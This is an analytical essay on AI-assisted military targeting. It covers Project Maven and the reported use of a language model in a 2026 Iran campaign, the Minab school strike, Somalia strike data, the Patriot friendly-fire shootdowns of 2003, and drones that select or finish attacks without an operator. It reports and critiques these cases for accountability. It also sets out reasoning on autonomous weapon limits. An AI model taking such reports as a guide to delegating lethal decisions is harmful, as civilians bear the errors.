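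Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the corps achieved this in 2022, while CSIS says it did so in the exercises of 2023 and 2024. The benchmark was a 2003 cell for urgent targets, which many people regard as the most efficient in American military history.

The claim is about efficiency and includes no error rate. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project while he commanded the corps, also judged its progress by targeting efficiency. The two staffing figures may not be comparable, because Probasco puts roughly 20 people in the corps's own targeting cell but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, some of whom may have supported it from elsewhere. An exercise with practice targets also leaves out most of the intelligence work behind a real target list. In a war, the 20 people in the cell depend on thousands of others who filled the databases over many years.

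Some of the gain is surely real. The corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but within two years the software was central to its targeting. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to go much further, with firing units making 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If ten teams shared that work equally, each would have 36 seconds per decision.

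Whether such speed leaves room for judgement depends on which part of the work the software shortens. If analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data, as Cukor estimated, a case that took 100 minutes included three minutes of analysis. Software that assembled the data instantly would make the work 33 times faster without shortening the analysis.

CSIS cites an unnamed official, quoted in Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, the 100-minute case would now take two minutes. Even if assembling the data took no time, the analysis would have had to shrink from three minutes to two. These are rough estimates that different people made for different purposes, but any headquarters faces a similar limit. Once software has taken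 over the collecting, a unit can go faster only by adding reviewers, handing some of the analysis to software or thinking less about each case.

### The first day of the Iran campaign

American forces, alongside Israel, began attacking Iran at 1:15 a.m. Eastern time on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military fact sheets and statements cited by Defense One (2026). The early targets included headquarters of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, ships, missile sites and air defences. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April.

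After the first day, the average was about 320 targets a day, which would give ten teams roughly 45 minutes for each. Review did not necessarily become more thorough. As a campaign goes on, forces use up the targets that staff prepared in peacetime, and a growing share of the rest are sites or vehicles found that week.

There is good evidence that Maven played a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in which five people familiar with the matter said both the American and Israeli militaries were using it in the campaign. CSIS says the software helped the United States strike the first 1,000 targets, which it calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

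Maven's contribution to the increase is much less certain. Manson, who has reported on Maven's use in Iran, told Tech Policy Press that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attributing the campaign's scale to "months and in some cases years" of planning against this particular set of targets. With enough aircraft and missiles, a force could attack 1,000 sites from such a list in a day even if no software had chosen any of them.

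Reports also conflict on what Claude, the language model inside Maven, did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The 1,000 figure is close to the number of targets struck, so somebody may have confused the two.

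Admiral Brad Cooper ran the campaign as head of US Central Command. On 11 March, when the total stood at 5,500 targets, he said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. In April he told reporters that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

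No public report shows Maven ordering a strike by itself, so Cooper is probably right. But his statement is true whether an officer spends an hour on one building or approves a list of 200 in a minute. Witnesses raised this problem at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, where, Oliverio reports, they said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Former officials gave a similar account to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They said the software had largely performed as programmed, but the people using it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also said that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes,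 Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. More careful review of each target would not have corrected the leaders' mistake, because reviewers check whether a target fits the commander's aims and have no say in whether those aims make sense.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The deadliest reported strike of the war came in its opening hours, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

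The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) both summarise it. Erfan's newsletter openly campaigns against the Trump administration. The two summaries agree on the main points, but they count as one source because both repeat Bloomberg's reporting.

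The error began when American databases kept labelling the school as military after it had separated from the Revolutionary Guard compound. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the official target database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on countries such as China. Analysts might therefore leave the entry for a naval site in a southern town unreviewed for years.

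By 2017, according to Erfan, builders had finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached the people who drew up targets. The Decoder reports that others reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry.

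The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the pitch and the playground had appeared, and probably already showed a school. This weakens Albergotti's suggestion that reviewers without older photographs for comparison had little reason to doubt the label. However, someone who expects a barracks and has not been asked to look for children can easily miss a playground.

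The compound had probably been on Central Command's target list for a long time. Albergotti's sources say the command has built this list over decades and that military lawyers examine it. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) expressed concern that the school had been on "lists of verified targets". It is unclear what "verified" involved. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is not known whether it asked intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

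Senior commanders may also have bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated, according to Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), which attributes the story to CNN. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, so the claim needs better support. If it is true, the commanders' decision to go ahead matters more than Maven's performance, because they knew the entries needed checking.

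Erfan writes that the military received an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February, and that staff had far less time to settle the targets than in earlier conflicts. With Maven, they built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. After deep staff cuts, no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Some personnel at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab.

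Erfan, following Bloomberg, says that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. Reported death tolls differ. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that at least 165 civilians were killed, while Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180.

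Later death tolls are lower. The Straits Times' *Six months on, grief still raw for Iran school parents* (2026) reported at least 155 deaths in August, when people were still searching for the bodies of three children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations mission counted 157 and saw grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The mission's count is probably the most reliable. Most of the dead were children, at least 123 by Bloomberg's count.

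The inquiry has moved slowly. By 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, an unnamed official told NPR, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was responsible. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had still released no findings more than 120 days after the strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been almost complete for months, and on 23 October EconoTimes said it was still unpublished.

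### Human error or over-reliance on AI

In an article published less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti blamed people. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. That information was not hard to find, since Reuters came across the school in Iranian business listings. The military was using AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, but people had put this fixed site on a list long before. On this account, more AI would have helped, because a program could have searched the internet for every address on the list.

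Bloomberg's account of the inquiry emphasizes the software much more. According to Chennamkulath, investigators found a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, the wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This seems to contradict Albergotti, but both could be right, since Maven could have taken a site that people had listed years earlier and recommended it for the first wave of attacks.

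Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a function to Maven that looks for such deficiencies. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is consistent with what Cooper says about the whole campaign, but it does not show how well anyone had checked the target.

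Albergotti is right about where the error began. The wrong label was older than Maven's use in targeting at Central Command, and planners working from paper would have copied it too. Lack of time on the day cannot be the whole explanation either, because people had reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, presumably without a deadline of minutes, and left the label unchanged. Another hour would have helped only if the reviewer had checked another source, such as a public map or the 2019 note.

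The reported finding about reliance on AI can be true even if this objection is correct. Staff who believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence had a reason not to look for it themselves, and could take the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. This is an error of omission, which can happen even when the software works as designed. Palantir's defence makes the finding more plausible, because if Maven was never meant to detect bad intelligence, staff who relied on it to do so left the intelligence unchecked.

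Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, holds the command responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence before a strike. He described targeting as a dying career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people to fill the jobs by 2017. A shortage of experienced targeting staff gives a command more reason to hope that software will catch its mistakes, while leaving fewer people who can notice the ones it misses.

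The unpublished report may show whether the Minab entry carried a date that reviewers could see, whether Maven ranked the site or only displayed it, and what Central Command had told its staff about the software's ability to detect old intelligence. If the training material said the software could do this, the staff's trust was reasonable and whoever wrote that claim is at fault.

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send the odd cases to people, an automatic check that Albergotti's argument implies. This would take reviewers little time. If the software flagged 50 sites out of 1,000, ten teams could spend an hour on each and finish in five hours. However, a school missing from public maps would be among the 950 unflagged sites, and reviewers would have more reason than before to assume that those were safe to strike. Central Command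 would need to keep checking a sample of unflagged sites by hand to estimate how many schools the software misses.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether this kind of software generally makes civilian deaths more or less likely. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for a pattern in Somalia, where American special forces received Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017. Airwars has records of alleged American strikes there going back to 2007, and Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists the results, and the last row is derived from them.

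| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

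Maven's developers wanted to find more targets and attack them sooner, and the rise in the number of strikes is consistent with that aim. If the software caused part of the rise, it could have led to more civilian deaths even without making individual strikes less accurate.

The increase in harm per strike is weaker evidence. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, so chance alone could produce a difference this large between two such periods. A few unusually deadly attacks can also greatly change the average number of deaths. The counts are minimums based on reports from places that few outsiders can visit, and better reporting in later years would look like an increase in harm.

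Looser rules are a strong rival explanation. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before that, forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, and dropping the near-certainty standard could easily have increased the number of civilians killed per strike.

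The timing supports this explanation. In January 2018, Airwars reported at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven reached Somalia only in the last weeks of that year, so the software could not have caused most of the increase.

The early software may also have had little influence on strikes, since special operators in Somalia at first disconnected it. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known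 conflicts. Manson writes that mistakes in Somalia carried less operational risk, which helps to explain why the military tested unproven software there.

The looser rules could therefore explain most or all of the rise, and the published numbers are not enough to tell whether Maven added to it. About nine of the 24 months in the earlier period already fell under the new rules, so comparing the two periods does not separate the effect of the software from that of the policy. Comparing those nine months with the nine after Maven's arrival would reduce the difference in formal rules, but it would leave few strikes to compare. It would be better to compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not, but Shabibi concedes that this is nearly impossible because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

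### Whether Maven has reduced harm

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The missing records make it impossible to establish whether Maven was to blame for the deaths in Somalia or whether it saved anyone. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept, which published the analysis jointly, that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures. CSIS likewise writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement. It bases this on users' ability to review and correct the software's labels quickly, which shows that good review is possible but not how often it happens.

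Shabibi also describes a strike during the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

The attack killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

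Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was in deciding what the vehicle meant, which was the commander's task. The commander had to decide during a raid, about a car that nobody had been watching a minute earlier. Better detection means commanders face more of these decisions, with no extra time to make them. Without the detection, the three men would probably have driven past. In other circumstances, the same ability could save civilians, for instance by detecting a car about to enter the area of a planned explosion.

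Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have horrific accidents but, he argues, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Researchers can test that claim because companies and regulators record crashes and miles driven. To make the same comparison for Maven, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used it and, for every strike, how long people reviewed each target and how many civilians died.

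## Human control when the weapon selects or completes the attack

Reviewers in the Iran campaign made their checks before anyone fired. With some weapons, software picks the target or steers towards it after firing, and people can at most call off the attack. How much control they keep depends on what they know at the last moment they can still stop it.

### Four ways to hand over the final step

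| What the person does | Example | What the person knows at the last chance to stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Patriot in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch | The current radar track, its label and any reply to an identification signal |
| Approves one target, which the weapon then pursues | A drone that locks on to a vehicle | What the video showed until the link failed |
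| Approves a class of targets in an area for a set time | A drone that circles and searches for radars | A forecast, made before launch, of what the weapon will find |
| Supervises, with a veto | Patriot in automatic mode | What the display shows, if the person is looking at it |

The table does not rank these arrangements by how much control they give. A supervisor with a veto can see a mistake as it happens, while an officer who approved attacks on "radars in this valley until noon" cannot once the weapon is out of contact. But the supervisor has to notice the mistake and use the veto, because the weapon fires if nobody acts. The officer does most of the thinking before launch, when there is usually more time.

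### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Armed forces have used such weapons longest in missile defence. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely.

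When the army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to take part in every step of an engagement. Patriot seemed to do well, and the army came to rely on the mode. Hawley warned about the human side of this reliance in a 1992 paper, and says the warning had no effect.

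### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Patriot's software sorts radar tracks partly by flight profile, and the Tornado's descent matched the profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery, and the crew had about one minute to decide. They sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

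The inquiry found that the software's criteria were far too broad, because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that might not show in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the surrounding air traffic. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

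The missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. In the 30 days the task force examined, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If aircraft had failed to answer a query on only 2 per cent of those sorties, there would have been about 90 silent friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. Patriot had to distinguish aircraft that did not reply from missiles by their flight profile, and the profile it used to identify missiles was broad.

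Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry described this crew as fully trained, but their course concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

US Central Command put more weight than the British inquiry on the fault in the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators blamed the failed transponder, concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, and found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

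According to the British summary, the crew decided to launch, so human approval did not prevent the mistake. Almost everything the crew knew in that minute came from the software's label and the lack of a radio reply.

### The American F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another human check before the system fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until somebody made it ready.

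On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare to fire. Because they were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile, Patriot's newest type, had its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 while searching for the nonexistent ballistic missile. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

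Central Command gives a different account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for a missile, the command centre made the same error, and then a second battery did too. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two launches. On this account, the order to fire was deliberate. Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), also describes the jet as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version than to his own later one. If Central Command is right, the second battery's agreement was weak evidence that the jet was a missile, because both batteries used the same kind of system and could easily make the same kind of mistake.

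An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

Tests before the war had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, according to Hawley's 2007 report, but crew training never included this information. The Army board criticised that training for its "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

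American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the two losses amount to about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of them caused damage.

Pilots can make the same mistake. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites sources who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Patriot's record shows that its crews added much less protection than the army assumed, but it doesn't show that a fully manual defence would have been safe.

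After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. No ballistic missiles came afterwards, so the rule was not tested against one. The Defense Science Board recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

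### The out-of-the-loop problem

Giving operators more control will not help much if their main job is to watch. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns, described a crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People who monitor an automatic system take in less of what is happening than people who do the task themselves, and they lose practice at it. When the system fails, they first have to work out what is going on. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

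In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people carried out a simulated control task with various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While it worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. In an earlier navigation task, people who had relied on an expert system took longer to decide after it failed, and these delays were associated with poorer situational awareness.

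Pooled results from 18 experiments show the same trade-off. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 when people had to take over after the automation failed. The correlation with situational awareness was −0.29, which was barely statistically significant, and some of the experiments found no harmful effects. Harmful effects were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

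For Patriot, this suggests that crews lose more when the system starts choosing shots than when it only labels tracks. The experiments covered fields such as aviation and process control, so they do not show how often an air defence crew would fail. But they give strong reason to doubt that a veto gives a person the same control as making the decision.

Hawley thinks practice matters as much as design. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Since 2003 the army has taught crews to question Patriot's labels and has added situations like the two shootdowns to their training. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became really good at the job. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made errors like those of 2003. Simulators help, but the rare situations in which a person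 most needs to intervene are the hardest to rehearse.

Programmers who supervise AI coding agents face much the same problem as soldiers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which draws partly on programmers' own accounts, describes them struggling to find even simple faults in code they did not write. In both cases, a person who has done little for hours has to step in as an expert at exactly the right moment.

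### Drones that finish the attack alone

The operator of a small attack drone usually steers by live video. Hills, buildings and jamming can cut the video link, often as the drone drops towards its target. Terminal guidance lets the drone complete the attack without the link. The operator marks an object on the screen while the picture is still good, and an onboard computer finds the same object in each new frame and steers the drone towards it.

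This moves the last informed decision earlier. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in 50 seconds. During that time a car at half that speed can travel 500 metres, and people can walk up to a parked truck. The operator can see them and turn the drone away if the link holds, but not if jamming has cut it. The Patriot crew had about as long, but they could use the time to think.

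Following an object is also much easier than finding one, because the software only needs to store what the operator marked. A drone that finds targets by itself needs a trained recognition model, a list of things to look for and a threshold, much as Maven does. A computer small enough to fit in a drone can now run such a model, so a software update might allow a weapon that could only follow marked targets to search for its own.

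Recent reports suggest that some drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine already search for targets themselves. Мартищенко's Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it, and without an operator"), quotes someone who is delighted that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away, when a person might not see it at all, and guides the drone with a little square. The square suggests that a person may still be watching a screen. If so, the software found the target and a person could have approved it, which would be less autonomy than the headline implies.

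The most serious case involves a Russian drone. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer that can run AI models, from the wreckage. Its object-recognition software was unencrypted, so they could read what the drone was programmed to look for.

That is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects by itself. It is weaker evidence about who selected this target, because an operator can use the same software to find an object and then approve the attack. A flight log would be more useful, particularly if it showed whether the link failed before or after the target first appeared. Even if nobody approved the target, people had chosen what the software should look for and sent the drone to a place where three people died. We also cannot infer from one wreck how common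 such attacks are.

Defenders may respond with decoys. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) ("It can no longer be stopped"), Maksym Savanevskyi explains why jamming may stop working against AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can achieve. A good dummy makes the attacker waste a drone. The same kind of mistake could kill the driver of a farm vehicle that the software misidentifies as a rocket launcher.

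Some makers still require a person to decide on the strike, as Anduril said it did with its Altius drone. This rule has practical as well as ethical reasons. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a model that recognises the type may not distinguish one side's tanks from the other's, while an operator may have heard on the radio that a friendly unit has just entered the village. The maker also bears less responsibility if the customer's own soldier approved the target. But the operator can't make the decision if the radio link fails, so the rule then holds only if the drone abandons the attack.

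### Jamming, swarms and short reaction times

That exception makes jamming a strong argument for delegation. УНН's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026) describes AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming. Without some autonomy, many of these weapons would be useless when their users most needed them. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* raises the question of how a country fighting for survival should weigh autonomy against ethics. Ukrainian units would understandably rather not wait for that question to be settled.

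In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called lost communications the strongest case for removing people from the immediate loop. It added that the same conditions make errors most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weapon. Both points are right, but they apply to different actions, and an army can allow one without allowing the other. Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a tank that a person has marked. It is a much weaker reason to let the drone look for another target if the tank has gone, because the drone could crash in an empty field instead.

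Swarms create a different problem, which exists even with perfect communications. If one person supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the supervisor has six seconds per target, with no breaks. With 40 drones, that falls to three seconds. An army can add supervisors, have each drone refer fewer decisions to them, or let most attacks go ahead without a real check. The last option is the easiest, and it can happen without an announced change of policy.

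ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover urgent defence. A five-second minimum would stop an army from giving one person 40 drones that refer targets at that rate, but it would not guarantee a good decision. The Patriot crew had a minute and still fired on the Tornado, because they had no quick way to find out that the label was wrong. A minimum time helps most when the supervisor can see something that the software did not use.

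In some cases there isn't time to spend even five seconds on each target. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, because people who insisted on checking every shot could let some through. The risk of hitting something friendly is also lower there, since few friendly objects fly like ballistic missiles. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests adapting the machine to the person by slowing it down or reducing what it may decide alone. This is sensible for an attacking drone, which can often circle for another minute, but a defender can't delay an incoming missile.

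### Setting limits in advance

Supporters of delegation argue that a person can exercise judgement before launch by choosing what kind of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long. An officer who limits a weapon to military radars on an uninhabited island for the next 20 minutes knows quite a lot about what it will hit, perhaps more than a tired supervisor who sees three seconds of video.

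A simple calculation shows what such limits can do. It assumes a group of drones with enough warheads to attack every vehicle that matches their target profile:

expected attacks on civilian vehicles = r × A × T × p

Here r is the number of civilian vehicles that pass through each square kilometre in an hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the time in hours, and p is the chance that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target.

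With two vehicles per square kilometre per hour, an area of 5 square kilometres, a duration of half an hour and a 1 per cent error rate, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05 per mission, or one in every 20 missions. If the officer allows 20 square kilometres for two hours, it rises to 0.8 per mission. The officer controls the area and duration directly, and can lower the error rate by choosing targets that civilians rarely resemble. A radar with a distinctive military signal is a better candidate than a pickup truck with men in the back.

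These limits fail when r or p changes after launch. If an evacuation route opens through the smaller area and traffic rises twentyfold, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.05 to 1. If snow instead raises the error rate to 10 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.5. The officer may have decided carefully in both cases, but no one can correct the decision if the link is down.

The Patriot system shows how such limits can fail. Its software was supposed to treat a track as an anti-radiation missile only if it met set criteria, but the criteria were so broad that a landing Tornado met them. Limits on where aircraft flew did not help either, because the Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return. The British inquiry thought it might have taken another route if planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. The people who plan movements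 through an area therefore have to know the limits on a weapon used there, as do the people who launch it, but civilians usually have no way of learning them.

ARI points out that Patriot and similar older systems follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they fired. The trained models in newer software have no list of rules to inspect. Wood and Rebera argue that users of such a system may be unable to set the right limits because they do not know which mistakes to guard against. For example, an officer who excludes a town because it has a hospital would not know to exclude a pattern of shadows if nobody had discovered that the model confuses it with a gun barrel.

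This objection is strongest against limits on target type, which depend on the model recognising the type correctly. Limits on area and duration still work even if the model misidentifies every target, provided the weapon can navigate and keep time. A drone that misidentifies targets can do little harm over an empty stretch of sea, but in a town even a very short mission depends on the model identifying them correctly.

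How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change, not on how long a drone's battery lasts. A runway will still be there tomorrow, but a building may already have changed use, as the school in Minab had. A column of tanks can scatter in minutes, and a street can fill with people even faster.

Designers could also make the weapon call off the attack when its target doesn't match what the officer expected. If the officer approved an attack on six tanks and the software detects 30 vehicles, the drone could turn back or ditch itself. This check needs no radio link. It would prevent an attack on an evacuation convoy, but not on a single civilian truck mistaken for one of the six tanks.

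## What law and policy require of the human decision-maker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies both to an officer who sets limits for a weapon before launch and to one who approves targets one at a time. It regulates how people fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, notes that the treaty's rules on military objectives and verification reflect customary law, which binds every state.

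The protocol places these duties on people who "plan or decide upon an attack", and it makes no exception for plans that software drafted. An officer who approves a software recommendation owes civilians the same care as one who found the target without software.

### Distinction and the rule for doubt

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Civilians keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because of that last phrase, a database entry that was correct when an analyst wrote it may no longer justify an attack ten years later.

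For some targets, what software detects is almost the same as what the officer must legally establish. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles is a military objective wherever it stands, so reliable detection of its signal provides most of the evidence needed to classify it as one. People are harder to classify this way because a nurse, a fighter and the fighter's brother may have very similar phone records. The officer therefore still needs evidence of what a person does, even if the software gives that person a high score.

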